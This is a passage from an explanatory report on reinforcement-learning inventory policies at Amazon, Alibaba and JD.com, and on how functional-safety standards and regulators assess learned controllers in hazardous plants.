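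Madeka and colleagues then ran a 26-week live trial in which they randomly assigned 10,000 products to the learned policy or to Amazon's existing system, which used a newsvendor policy. The learned policy held about 12% less stock (±6 points), and the difference in revenue was not statistically significant. Random assignment makes this the strongest design among the ordering studies, since the two groups differed at the start only by chance.

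The paper gives no margin of error for revenue, however, and a small loss of sales could cancel the savings from holding less stock. For a retailer with annual sales of $1 billion and $100 million of stock, cutting stock by 12% would save $1.2 million a year if capital costs 10%. Losing 0.5% of sales at a 25% margin would cost $1.25 million. The groups may also have affected each other, because a customer who finds one product sold out may buy a similar one from the other group.

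### Where replay breaks down

Sales records don't show what customers would have bought from an empty shelf. If 50 people want a product and the shop has 30, the record shows 30 sales. A policy trained on that record will order too little, causing more empty shelves and even lower sales figures for the next round of training. Most of the missing demand never returns, since surveys cited by Madeka and colleagues suggest that only 15–23% of customers will wait for an out-of-stock product.

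An online shop can estimate the missing demand from page views. Amazon's correction is:

corrected demand = recorded sales + purchase rate × views while out of stock

If 5% of views normally lead to a purchase, 30 recorded sales and 400 views while out of stock give a corrected demand of 50. This correction adds the average number of missed sales, 20, but the real number might have been 12 or 31. The replayed demand therefore varies less than real demand, which makes policies that hold little spare stock look better than they are. Alibaba's method uses the time of day when the product ran out. If half of a day's sales normally come before noon, a product that sold its last unit at noon after 30 sales gets a demand of 60. This estimate could be badly wrong on the day of a flash sale, when most customers buy in the first hour. Neither method helps if the stock record wrongly shows units on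 an empty shelf.

Madeka and colleagues extend their proof to estimated demand by adding a term for the error in the estimates. More products reduce the sampling error but not this term, so a retailer with a million products and poor demand estimates can still get an inaccurate result.

Suppliers can also respond to the orders. In the Amazon replay, suppliers always delivered the full quantity, and orders could be any size. Madeka and colleagues warn that such differences from reality can invalidate a comparison between policies. For example, if suppliers often deliver only 60 of 100 units ordered, a policy that always buys a little too much may do better in practice than one that looked ideal in the replay.

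Delivery times cause a similar problem, because a week without an order leaves no record of how long delivery would have taken. Amazon therefore drew delivery times from a forecast. A follow-up, *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023), adds a learned model of how orders arrive.

Promotions can also make replayed demand misleading. Suppose the old policy bought 1,000 coats too many and the shop cut the price to clear them, causing a surge in recorded demand. A replay gives the same surge to a policy that never bought the extra coats, even though the shop would then have had no surplus to clear. A retailer can treat planned events such as a national holiday as exogenous, but not clearance sales that its own orders caused.

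Finally, replaying one product at a time leaves out the space that products share. A thousand orders that are each reasonable can arrive on the same Monday at a warehouse that can unload only half of them. *Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness* (Liu, Liu and Eisenach, 2025) handles shared limits by forecasting a shadow price, an extra charge for using scarce capacity. The shadow price works like the Lagrange multiplier in constrained training, and if it is too low, it will still let too many orders through.

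### A policy that kept buying after an earthquake

Replay can expose rare failures if the history contains the events that cause them. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon's training method on sales from the Ecuadorian grocer Corporación Favorita. They trained policies on a part of 2013 that did not include Christmas, then replayed demand from January 2014 onwards, including the April 2016 earthquake, when sales rose sharply.

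Some policies responded to the surge with very large orders and then continued to buy as stock piled up. Training had never taken them to such high stock levels, so their decisions there were essentially arbitrary. To prevent this, Maggiar and colleagues used a known property of good ordering policies. One more unit in stock should reduce the order, but by no more than one unit:

−1 ≤ change in order per extra unit of stock ≤ 0

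During training they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a policy violated this condition. They trained 200 policies with the penalty and 200 without it, each on 1,000 products. The median rewards were almost identical, at 2,200 and 2,198. But the mean reward without the penalty was about −735,000, because a few policies failed catastrophically. A developer who trained one policy and got a typical result would have had no warning of these failures. When the team trained on 10,000 products, the mean without the penalty was 2,232, close to the median of 2,240.

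The penalty applies only to stock levels that occur during training, so it makes the runaway loop less likely without ruling it out. A cap on total stock, like the one at the 100-tonne store, would stop the loop whatever the network had learned.

### The ordering formula in DeepStock

Earlier attempts to apply reinforcement learning to ordering had mixed results. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a 2022 benchmark by Gijsbrechts and others found that reinforcement learning could match strong conventional rules on some problems, but only after extensive tuning. Alibaba's DeepStock needs less tuning because it builds two ideas from inventory theory into the policy.

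One is base-stock ordering, Tmall's rule of ordering max(target − stock on hand and in transit, 0). The other makes the target depend directly on demand. The network chooses five weights, which the formula applies to recent sales, longer-term sales, a short-term forecast, a long-term forecast and a constant.

For example, suppose a product recently sold 40 units a day and 30 over the longer term, and the two forecasts are 45 and 35. The network chooses the weights 2, 1, 5, 4 and 10:

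target = 2 × 40 + 1 × 30 + 5 × 45 + 4 × 35 + 10 = 485

With 150 units on hand and 210 in transit, the order is 485 − 360 = 125. If another 200 units were in transit, the order would be zero.

The formula allows any order that a retailer could place. The network also receives the stock figures, so it could order 300 units in the same situation by raising the target to 660. But the formula changes the starting point for learning. An untrained network that outputs orders directly might order 125 units whether the warehouse held none or 5,000. With the formula, orders normally fall as stock rises, even before training. Xie and colleagues found that this kept stock within a narrower range during training, so the learner visited each stock level more often and its estimates improved faster.

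They measured the benefit on artificial data by counting how many combinations of training settings they had to try before each method beat Amazon's. PPO took 32 combinations without the base-stock formula and seven with it. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns the long-run value of each order and adjusts the policy to increase that value, took 17 without the formula and 11 with it.

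Because the formula only steers learning, it sets no maximum order, and a warehouse with limited space still has to cap the target.

### The offline test

Alibaba trained policies on 50,000 products from July to September 2024, used another 5,000 to choose between versions, and tested them on replayed demand for 5,000 products from February to April 2025. Each method had ten training attempts, and each DDPG attempt took about a day. The table shows how much worse each version was than the one Alibaba chose, DDPG with both parts of the formula. A minus sign means the version did better. Turnover time is average stock divided by average daily sales, which is roughly how long a unit stays in the warehouse.

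| Version | DDPG: days out of stock (percentage points) | DDPG: turnover time (days) | Amazon's method: days out of stock (percentage points) | Amazon's method: turnover time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | +10.10 | +6.13 | +2.10 | −1.25 |
| Base stock only | +6.03 | +6.46 | +2.18 | −2.81 |
| Demand weights only | +4.41 | −0.41 | +1.74 | +3.80 |
| Both parts | 0 | 0 | +1.91 | +0.23 |

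Without the formula, DDPG held more stock, yet the share of days with products out of stock was 10.10 percentage points higher. This large gap shows how much the formula helps DDPG when there is little time for tuning. The best alternative, Amazon's method with base stock, came much closer, with 2.18 percentage points more stockouts but 2.81 days less turnover time. Alibaba treats roughly two days of turnover time as equivalent to one percentage point of stockouts, so Amazon's method was worse overall by the equivalent of only about 0.8 percentage points (2.18 − 2.81 ÷ 2).

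The later test period is a useful check of whether the policy still works some months after its training data end. But the test compares only learned policies, so it can't show whether any of them beats Alibaba's existing system. It also relies on estimated demand for the days when a product sold out.

### Three live comparisons at Alibaba

Xie and colleagues report three comparisons from real operation, each with a different design.

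| Period | Products under the new policy | Compared with | Days out of stock | Turnover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of international products | The other 90%, before and after | −0.83 percentage points | −9.53 days |
| April 2025 | All international products | Simulation of the old policy | No distinguishable change | −1 day |
| April 2025 | 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old policy | No distinguishable change | −2 days |
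| July–August 2025 | International products | July–August 2024 | Not noticeably worse | −20% |

The July 2024 pilot used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in the treated group:

effect = (pilot after − pilot before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose turnover time falls from 60 to 48 days in the pilot and from 40 to 38 elsewhere. The estimated effect is −12 − (−2) = −10 days. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a busy month. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new policy. An earlier pricing study on Tmall, described in the economics survey, checked this by comparing matched groups of products under the same pricing policy and found almost identical scores (1.00 and 0.99). Xie and colleagues report no such check for the pilot.

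The assumption is doubtful in the pilot because Alibaba "cherry-picked" products with poor results. Some of those products had probably just had a bad month and would have improved anyway, through regression to the mean. For example, if every product has a long-run turnover time of 40 days and chance moves it to 30 or 50 in any given month, the worst tenth in one month will all be at 50. The next month they will average 40, while the average for the other products will rise from 38.9 to 40. Difference-in-differences would then give an effect of −10 − 1.1 = −11.1 days for a policy that did nothing.

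Regression to the mean may not explain the whole 9.53 days, because products also differ in lasting ways, and a better policy has more to improve when products are badly managed. The pilot can't separate these explanations. Alibaba could have separated them by selecting twice as many problem products and randomly assigning half to the new policy, since both halves would then have recovered from bad luck equally. The result also doesn't apply to ordinary products. In April 2025, with every international product included, the estimated reduction was one day.

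The April rollout left no international products under the old policy, so they had no control group. The 13% of domestic products still under the old policy might have served as one, but the paper doesn't use them. Alibaba instead simulated what the old policy would have done in April, using the actual order intervals and delivery times. The comparison is therefore between measured and calculated stock, much like the one behind the energy saving claimed for the compressors.

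Alibaba puts the reduction in stock at 350 million yuan, or 7% of an average stock of 5 billion. The estimated saving in capital costs is 13.3 million yuan a year. If the simulation overstated the old policy's stock by about 7%, the gain would disappear. Alibaba could test for this error by running the new policy through the same simulator and comparing the result with what happened in April.

The comparison between summers is the weakest evidence for the size of the gain, because suppliers, products and demand can change in a year. Xie and colleagues chose July and August because Tmall has no major promotions then, and they acknowledge that they did not control for many other factors. They still count the result as evidence of stability. Alibaba aims to retrain the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, and the two months included retraining. If a retrained policy had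 behaved like the runaway policies in the Ecuadorian test, average stock would probably have risen sharply.

This is reasonable evidence against frequent large failures, but only weak evidence against rare ones. If Alibaba retrained twice in those months and both retrainings succeeded, the failure rate per retraining could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Each new version therefore needs its own test before release. The economics survey calls DeepStock the clearest public case of a learned policy running a whole replenishment operation, but adds that nobody has independently audited the figures.

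### JD.com and Alibaba's human buyers

The Chinese retailer JD.com used a different training method. Qi, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, calculated what the best orders would have been in hindsight and trained a network to imitate them. Madeka and colleagues object that a policy trained this way doesn't learn how to handle uncertainty. If demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120, the best order in hindsight is either 80 or 120, and the network can't learn from either figure how much spare stock is worth holding.

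In a field experiment at JD.com, Qi and colleagues report substantial reductions in both holding and stockout costs compared with the company's existing practice. Cutting both is better evidence than cutting one, because any retailer can hold less stock by accepting more stockouts. The more modest claim from Amazon's trial and Alibaba's April comparison is that stock fell without a detectable loss of sales or availability.

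Alibaba's earlier study, *AI vs. human buyers* (2023), describes the change from a system that advised buyers to one whose orders were final. When buyers can ignore the system's advice, it is hard to compare that advice with their decisions. A buyer who hears that a supplier is in trouble may override the system for that product, which would then do badly no matter who placed the order. The buyer's record looks poor because they took on the hard cases. Making the system's orders final removes this bias, but then there is no buyer who might catch a mistake.

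The system in that study also learned how suppliers responded to orders, including how long they took and what share they delivered. This addressed one of the main weaknesses of simple replay. However, Xie and colleagues say it needed a separate model for each group of similar products. DeepStock uses one model for all products, and its training assumes a fixed delivery time.

*Robotic and human buyers*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, reports that the algorithm could outperform people during severe disruption, partly because it did not overreact to risk. This is not true of all learned policies, since some in the Ecuadorian replay overreacted far more than a sensible buyer would. People also have information that an algorithm lacks. Linwei Xin, who worked on both Alibaba studies, said in the article that suppliers may share inside information with a buyer, and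 that products with frequent promotions need coordination with the marketing team.

### Shortages that could injure somebody

For most products in these studies, a shortage means a lost sale. But a shortage can endanger people when a hospital runs out of a medicine or a plant lacks a spare part for its emergency cooling. Even an ordinary shortage can start a dangerous sequence of events, as the missing solvent did at Synthron.

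An average over many products can hide such a shortage. Suppose a company stocks 100,000 products, of which 100 are critical. If a new policy raises the share of days out of stock from 1% to 20% for the critical products, the overall share rises by only 0.019 percentage points. An equally small improvement across the other products would cancel that rise. Alibaba breaks its April results down by sales volume, which doesn't measure how harmful a shortage would be.

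The choice of average can reverse a comparison. Maggiar and colleagues compared a learned policy with a conventional one that first forecasts demand and then calculates the order. When products were weighted by demand, the learned policy met all of a week's demand 78.1% of the time, against 77.9% for the conventional policy. When every product counted equally, the conventional policy did better, with 85.7% against 85.4%. The differences are small, but they suggest that the learned policy favoured products that sell in large numbers. The demand-weighted figure barely reflects products that rarely sell, such as a spare part needed once in two years.

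Rare demand also weakens the replay itself. If a part is needed at random, on average once every two years, 88% of 90-day histories contain no demand for it. A policy judged on sales and purchase costs, as in Amazon's replay, would do best in those histories by holding no stock. Alibaba's measure avoids this error because it counts an empty shelf as a stockout even if nobody wants the product that day. But it scores 30 products each missing for one day the same as one product missing for 30 days, although the single long shortage could be much worse if the product is a medicine.

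Live trials provide little data on critical items. If 50 of the products under a new policy were critical, a 26-week trial would cover 25 product-years. Even if no serious shortage occurred in that time, the rate could still be as high as about 12% per product per year under the 3 ÷ n rule. This calculation assumes that shortages are independent, but one failed supplier could cause several.

A firm can handle critical items with a separate rule that a pharmacist or maintenance engineer sets and the learned policy can't change:

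order = max(learned order, minimum − stock on hand and in transit)

If the minimum is 40 units, with 10 on hand and 5 in transit, the order is at least 25 even if the policy proposes none. The minimum protects against a policy that orders too little, but not against a supplier that fails to deliver. A hospital also needs a second supplier or an approved substitute, and a plant may have to shut down safely if a part doesn't arrive.

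## What safety standards and assessors accept as evidence

A safety assessor, an engineer who judges whether protective equipment is good enough, needs evidence of what could hurt somebody, which equipment prevents it, and how rarely that equipment fails. Replaying past demand and running live trials can show a retailer that an ordering policy saves money, but they don't provide this evidence. Most learned controllers are not part of the protective equipment, but their decisions can affect how often the plant needs it.

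### From a hazard to a safety function

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. According to *AI at work* (2021), IEC 61511 covers the process industry, and IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 are the main related standards for machinery. They all follow broadly the same process.

Suppose a learned controller sets the flow of a flammable liquid into a tank. A hazard team finds that the tank could overflow and the vapour could ignite. The team estimates how often this would seriously injure somebody and compares the estimate with the highest rate the company accepts. If the estimate is higher, the team specifies a safety function, such as "close the inlet valve within ten seconds when the level reaches 95%". It also gives the function a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often the function may fail.

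Engineers verify each stage of the design against the previous one, for example by checking that the program uses the specified 95% level. They validate the finished function by simulating a high level at the installed sensor and timing the valve. After that, they must review every change for its effect on the earlier steps. If a new pump fills the tank twice as fast, a valve that takes ten seconds to operate may be too slow.

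*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that the standards treat random faults and systematic errors differently. Random faults, such as a relay wearing out, occur at measurable rates, so engineers can calculate whether they are rare enough. A systematic error, such as a wrong number in a program, causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and a second copy of the program would contain the same error. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies mainly on prescribed development methods, which are stricter at higher safety integrity levels. These methods start from a written specification, but a neural network learns its behaviour in training, so engineers can't check its weights against a specification line by line.

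### Why a dispatcher is normally not a safety function

IEC 61508 defines a safety function by its purpose, which is to achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. A furnace dispatcher is meant to finish lots on time, and an ordering policy is meant to keep shelves stocked cheaply. Either could contribute to an accident, but normally nobody relies on them to prevent one. The hazard team treats their mistakes as possible causes of danger that other equipment has to handle.

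Software can start performing a safety function without being changed. Suppose a scheduler has never sent two incompatible chemicals to the same vessel, so a manager removes the interlock that guarded against this. The site now relies on the scheduler for protection, so the scheduler is performing a safety function without the evidence required for one. Similarly, if nothing else limits deliveries to the 100-tonne hazardous store, the ordering filter is a safety function, although the learned policy behind it is not.

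IEC 61508 can also apply to software that only gives advice. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) gives the example of decision-support tools whose wrong results may affect safety. A firm therefore can't assume that running a controller in advisory mode exempts it from the standard.

### The risk with and without an independent shutdown

Hess and colleagues express the risk as a product of four factors:

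rate of severe harm = R(HB) × P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)

R(HB) is the rate of hazardous behaviour, and P(E | HB) is the chance that such behaviour leads to a critical event. P(C | E) is the chance that nobody and nothing controls that event, and P(S | C) is the chance that severe harm follows. The result must not exceed the rate the company accepts. The table applies the formula to the tank, using invented figures.

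| Factor | Without a shutdown | With an independent shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Controller pushes the level dangerously high | 2 times a year | 2 times a year |
| The level keeps rising towards an overflow | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nothing stops it | 0.1 (operators fail) | 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 |
| Severe harm follows | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rate of severe harm | 0.004 a year, or once in 250 years | 0.00008 a year, or once in 12,500 years |

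If the company accepts severe harm once in 10,000 years, the risk without a shutdown is 40 times too high. A shutdown that fails no more than once in 40 demands would reduce the risk to the accepted level. The shutdown in the table meets this requirement because it fails once in 50 demands.

The company could instead try to meet the target by improving the controller. The controller could then push the level dangerously high only once in 20 years, rather than twice a year. Under the 3 ÷ n rule, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take 60 years of operation without such an event. Engineers can test a shutdown valve in an afternoon, although estimating how often one fails also requires records from many valves.

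### Operating hours and integrity levels

IEC 61508 sets two scales for the integrity levels, one for functions that the plant needs at most once a year, such as the tank's shutdown, and another for functions that it needs more often or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
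| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

A controller that adjusts valves all day would be assessed by its failures per hour. The first closed-loop run at Yokkaichi lasted 35 days, or 840 hours. With no failures, this gives an upper bound of about 0.0036 failures per hour, roughly 360 times the highest rate allowed for SIL 1. Four years without a failure would lower the bound to about 0.00009, still almost nine times too high. Reaching the SIL 1 limit of 0.00001 would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years. Ten identical plants could collect those hours in about three and a half years, but only if they all ran the same unchanged controller and their failures were independent.

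These figures show that the ENEOS controller's record, though impressive by industrial standards, is far too short to establish even the lowest safety integrity level. That is not a failing, since ENEOS does not claim a level for the controller. All the other protection was active during operation, so the record also doesn't show how often the model alone would have caused harm. Enough hours would still not be sufficient, because IEC 61508 also requires evidence about how the developers specified and built the software.

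Under the standard, a firm also can't claim a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 per hour, or about once in 11 years, for an ordinary control system unless it designs the system as safety-related. The tank controller would need a rate of once in 20 years to make the shutdown unnecessary, so the company couldn't use that argument however long the clean record was.

### International guidance on AI in safety systems

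ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is the main international document on this subject. It notes that established functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid its use. It describes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and in the design of safety functions. It classifies each application by usage level. The examples in the table are not from TR 5469.

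| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A network that decides when to shut down a reactor |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that diagnoses wear in a shutdown valve |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that helps to design shutdown logic |
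| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can't make automated decisions | A tool that helps to write a diagnostic program |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The tank's learned controller |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect on it | An ordering policy for ordinary shop goods |

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that give it the required properties. For Class III, they can't identify sufficient methods. A small linear model with a known physical basis might be Class I, while a deep network would usually be harder to place in that class. The usage level and the class together indicate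 how difficult the safety argument will be.

The tank controller belongs at Level C because it affects how often the plant needs the shutdown, and TR 5469 gives this kind of effect as its example of Level C. A firm that wants to treat its controller as Level D has to show that the controller can't influence the safety function. Running the controller on a separate computer would not be enough if the controller still moves the same liquid.

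The certification company Nemko points out that the document is a technical report, so it contains guidance rather than requirements. A successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is to contain requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. BSI, the British standards body, says that a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series. Parts 1 and 2 entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026, and ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any of the three parts yet. A firm that needs approval now has to build its case on the existing standards and explain how it deals with the parts that don't fit a learned component.

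### Keeping learning outside the safety function

The more cautious approach is to treat the learned controller as untrusted and rely on conventional protection. Its main advantage is that the assessor only has to understand a sensor, some simple logic and a valve. Engineers have decades of failure data on such parts and can test the complete function on site. The firm can also improve the controller without rebuilding the shutdown system. ENEOS took this approach when it kept its alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown active.

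A safety filter fits this approach if engineers design and assess it as a protective function. Hess and colleagues argue that a filter lowers P(C | E), the chance that a critical event gets out of control. They also point out that IEC 61508 recommends formal methods (specifying and verifying a design mathematically), especially at higher integrity levels. However, a filter reduces risk only for hazards engineers have identified, under the conditions they have specified. Its sensors and computer also have to meet the required integrity level. If the filter shares a computer with the network, one crash can disable both.

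The calculation for the tank assumed that the operators and the shutdown fail independently. Suppose instead that one critical event in 100 comes from a stuck gauge that the controller, the operators and the shutdown all rely on. Nothing stops the overflow in those cases, which are called common-cause failures. The chance that an event gets out of control rises from 0.002 to about 0.012, and severe harm becomes about six times as likely, or roughly once in 2,100 years. A separate sensor, preferably of a different type, removes this cause, but it also has to work. Buncefield's independent switch was inoperable.

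Learning may add a less obvious common cause of failure. A network is most likely to behave strangely in conditions missing from its training, such as an unusually cold night, when valves may also stick and operators may be busy with other problems. The hazard team should therefore not assume that average failure rates apply in such conditions.

Reliable protection can also be inadequate if it is needed too often. If a new version of the controller pushed the level dangerously high 200 times a year, operators would miss about two critical events a year, and the shutdown would have to handle them. The rate of severe harm would be 0.008 a year, or 80 times the company's target, even though the shutdown was as reliable as before. Two demands a year would also take the shutdown outside the low-demand scale, so the team would have to reassess it. Production figures may look excellent even as the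 protection acts more often, so a plant should count how often it acts and stop the learned controller if the count exceeds the rate in the hazard analysis.

The hardest cases are hazards that no interlock can reliably stop. At Synthron, an automatic shutdown triggered by pressure might have come too late, because nearly all the reactive ingredient was already in the vessel. Other harm builds up slowly, for example when a controller saves energy by running equipment in a way that speeds up corrosion. IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design above protective devices. At Synthron, that could have meant feeding the ingredient gradually or using a vessel whose cooling could handle any batch that fit. Where such a design is impossible, engineers can set a maximum charge for each recipe and enforce it outside the learned scheduler. Slow damage needs inspection and limits on how the equipment may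 run.

These problems are manageable in many plants, so they don't rule out the approach. But having an interlock isn't a complete safety argument. The firm also has to show that the interlock is independent, that demands on it stay within the assumed rate, and that something else covers the hazards it can't stop.

### Qualifying the learned component

The alternative is to collect enough evidence about the learned component to rely on it for safety. The case for this is strongest when conventional equipment can't do the job, for instance when a mobile robot has to recognise a person among moving machines. Stopping can also be dangerous in some processes, so avoiding the hazard may be better than shutting everything down. Bragg and Habli (2018) warned in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that excessive constraints can sometimes reduce overall safety. They proposed an argument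 that the system is always in a safe configuration, moving safely to another, or failing safely, but left the supporting evidence to later work.

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) set out how to collect such evidence. Their method, AMLAS-RL, adapts a method designed for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. It produces parts of an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. They demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in unsafe zones.

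The six stages are:

1. **Safety scoping.** The team describes the system and its surroundings and decides what the learned component must achieve. For the vehicle, the requirements were to reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates these into requirements that the developers can use. For reinforcement learning they usually concern whole sequences of actions, because a single turn of the wheels may be harmless or dangerous depending on what follows.
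3. **Data management.** A simulator replaces the fixed dataset of supervised learning, so the team has to justify its accuracy and coverage. The developers plan their training and tests, while a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see.
4. **Model learning.** The developers train the controller, record their choices, including the reward, and run their own tests.
5. **Verification.** The separate team tests the finished controller, concentrating on situations where it might be unsafe.
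6. **Deployment.** The team tests the controller within the complete system and logs the sequences of actions that lead to failures.

In the vehicle example, the developers ran 1,000 random trials. The verification team ran another 500, then 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It also built a simplified probability model from 5,000 trials and used the model to calculate the results.

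| Measure | Developers' trials | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared to pass until the team tested it near the obstacle, where it failed the requirements for reaching the goal and for unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to stage 3, and they describe stage 6 but do not carry it out. The failure near the obstacle is a good reason to use hidden, targeted tests, since three sets of results from random starts had shown no problems.

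An assessor would still have several objections to the passing results. With 1,000 trials, the 95% margin of error on the share of successful missions is about three percentage points, so a result of 60.2% doesn't establish that the true figure is at least 60%. With 250 trials the margin is about six points, so the 57.6% near the obstacle doesn't prove a failure. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the tests report only an average, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even when the average is 16. The published formulas for the probability model also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require at least 60% of missions to end in a collision. This is probably a typing error, since the reported results make sense, but an assessor would have to check the code.

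The requirements are acceptable for a demonstration but far too weak for a vehicle working near people. Imrie and colleagues plan to try the method on a physical robot next, so it has yet to produce a complete safety case for real equipment.

For dispatching, ordering and most process control, keeping learning outside the safety function is currently the better choice. Conventional protection exists for many of the hazards, and a firm needs far less data to show that this protection is reliable. AMLAS-RL is still useful there for the more modest purpose of checking assumptions in the risk calculation. The tank's calculation assumes two dangerous level rises a year, and targeted tests of the controller can show whether this is reasonable.

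### Japan's plant-safety guidelines

In Japan, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes has issued official guidance specifically for refineries and chemical plants, the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). The guidelines let a learned component have a small safety role, and the evidence they require depends on how much other protection the plant has.

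The plant owner first sets a level for avoiding harm, called the AISL, which can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. The table simplifies the quick assessment and omits a row for slight harm that the people at risk could easily avoid.

| Worst result of a wrong output | Output takes effect directly | A person confirms it first | Output is only supplementary information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment |
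| Injury needing treatment, or damage of ¥10 million or more | Full SIL assessment | Full SIL assessment | 0.2 |
| A scratch, or damage below ¥10 million | Full SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a wrong valve setting could cause ¥5 million of damage but no injury. In advisory mode, the controller needs level 0.2. In closed-loop operation, the same controller needs a full SIL assessment because nobody checks its output before it takes effect. If that assessment assigns SIL 2 or higher to the learned component, the owner must redesign the system. The guidelines base this ban on the state of international discussion in March 2021. If the result is SIL 1, the component gets AISL 1, but under the guidelines, meeting AISL 1 does not make it a SIL 1 component.

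They also distinguish two kinds of protection that firms might confuse. An external safety mechanism, such as a safety filter, monitors the learned component's output and limits or overrides it. If engineers have designed it to the functional safety standards and it runs constantly, it can lower the AISL from 0.2 to 0.1. An independent safety system, such as an interlock, keeps the equipment safe whatever the learned component does. The owner can count it when judging the worst result, so a reliable interlock can move a controller to a lower row of the table, possibly to level 0.

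The AISL and a separate performance level then determine how strict the requirements are for eight qualities of the component. These include the coverage of its data, the stability of the trained model and the maintenance of its quality in use. The council also supplies a form for recording the evidence, along with completed examples, one of them from Yokogawa and JSR, which developed the Yokkaichi controller.

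The scheme puts money and injury on one scale, with ¥100 million of damage treated like a death. That is reasonable for deciding when to do more analysis, but an assessor can't tell from the resulting level whether anyone could be hurt, so the owner should record the two separately. The guidelines also cover only the learned component at one site, not hardware, other software or cybersecurity. A firm that installs the same controller at a second plant has to assess it again.

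### What retraining makes invalid

In conventional software, an engineer can often change one function and show that the rest of the program is unaffected. Retraining a network can change its response to every input, including responses its developers were satisfied with. TR 5469 warns that continuously improving a model undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. The table separates evidence that depends on the old network from evidence that doesn't.

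| Evidence | After retraining for the same task and limits |
|---|---|
| Simulation results and sensitivity checks | Invalid for the new network, so developers must repeat them |
| Clean operating hours | No longer count towards the network's failure rate |
| Proof of a safety filter | Still valid if it covers any proposed action and the plant hasn't changed |
| Tests of the interlock | Still valid for the interlock |
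| Claim that the interlock is sufficient | Needs review, because the new network may cause more demands |
| Hazard analysis | Still a sound starting point, but the team must check for new behaviour |

To review the claim about the interlock, the firm should estimate the new demand rate in simulation and then watch it closely during a limited trial.

Frequent retraining also prevents a controller from building up a long record. A process controller retrained every six weeks, the interval Alibaba aims for with its ordering policy, would run for at most 1,008 hours per version. Even with no failures, the upper bound on a version's failure rate would be at least about 0.003 per hour, 300 times the SIL 1 limit. A firm could argue that successive versions are similar enough to combine their hours, but it would need evidence of that similarity, especially in rare conditions.

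Changes in the plant can invalidate evidence even if the network stays the same. Bragg and Habli note that a safety case is valid only while its predictions about the system and its surroundings remain true. It may therefore need a new review when operators change the feedstock, replace a sensor, install a faster pump or let the controller move a valve further.

Tests also provide weaker evidence when they are reused after retraining. If the vehicle's developers responded to its failure by training it on starts near the obstacle, repeating the same 250 trials would be a much weaker check than the first time. The verification team would need to test situations the developers hadn't seen, and repeat the ordinary trials in case the vehicle had become worse at something it could do before.

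## What laws and security agencies require

Assessors use safety standards to judge what counts as good evidence, but a firm has to produce that evidence only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. European law on AI imposes its strictest duties on systems that could injure people, so those duties apply to a learned emergency stop but normally not to dispatching and ordering. Process-safety laws apply to hazardous plants whatever software they run. Security agencies have also published detailed advice, which has no legal force.

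### Advice from nine security agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is for owners of critical infrastructure, such as water and power systems. Every action under it is voluntary, according to its disclaimer, so a firm that ignores it breaks no law, although the firm's customers could write parts of it into a contract.

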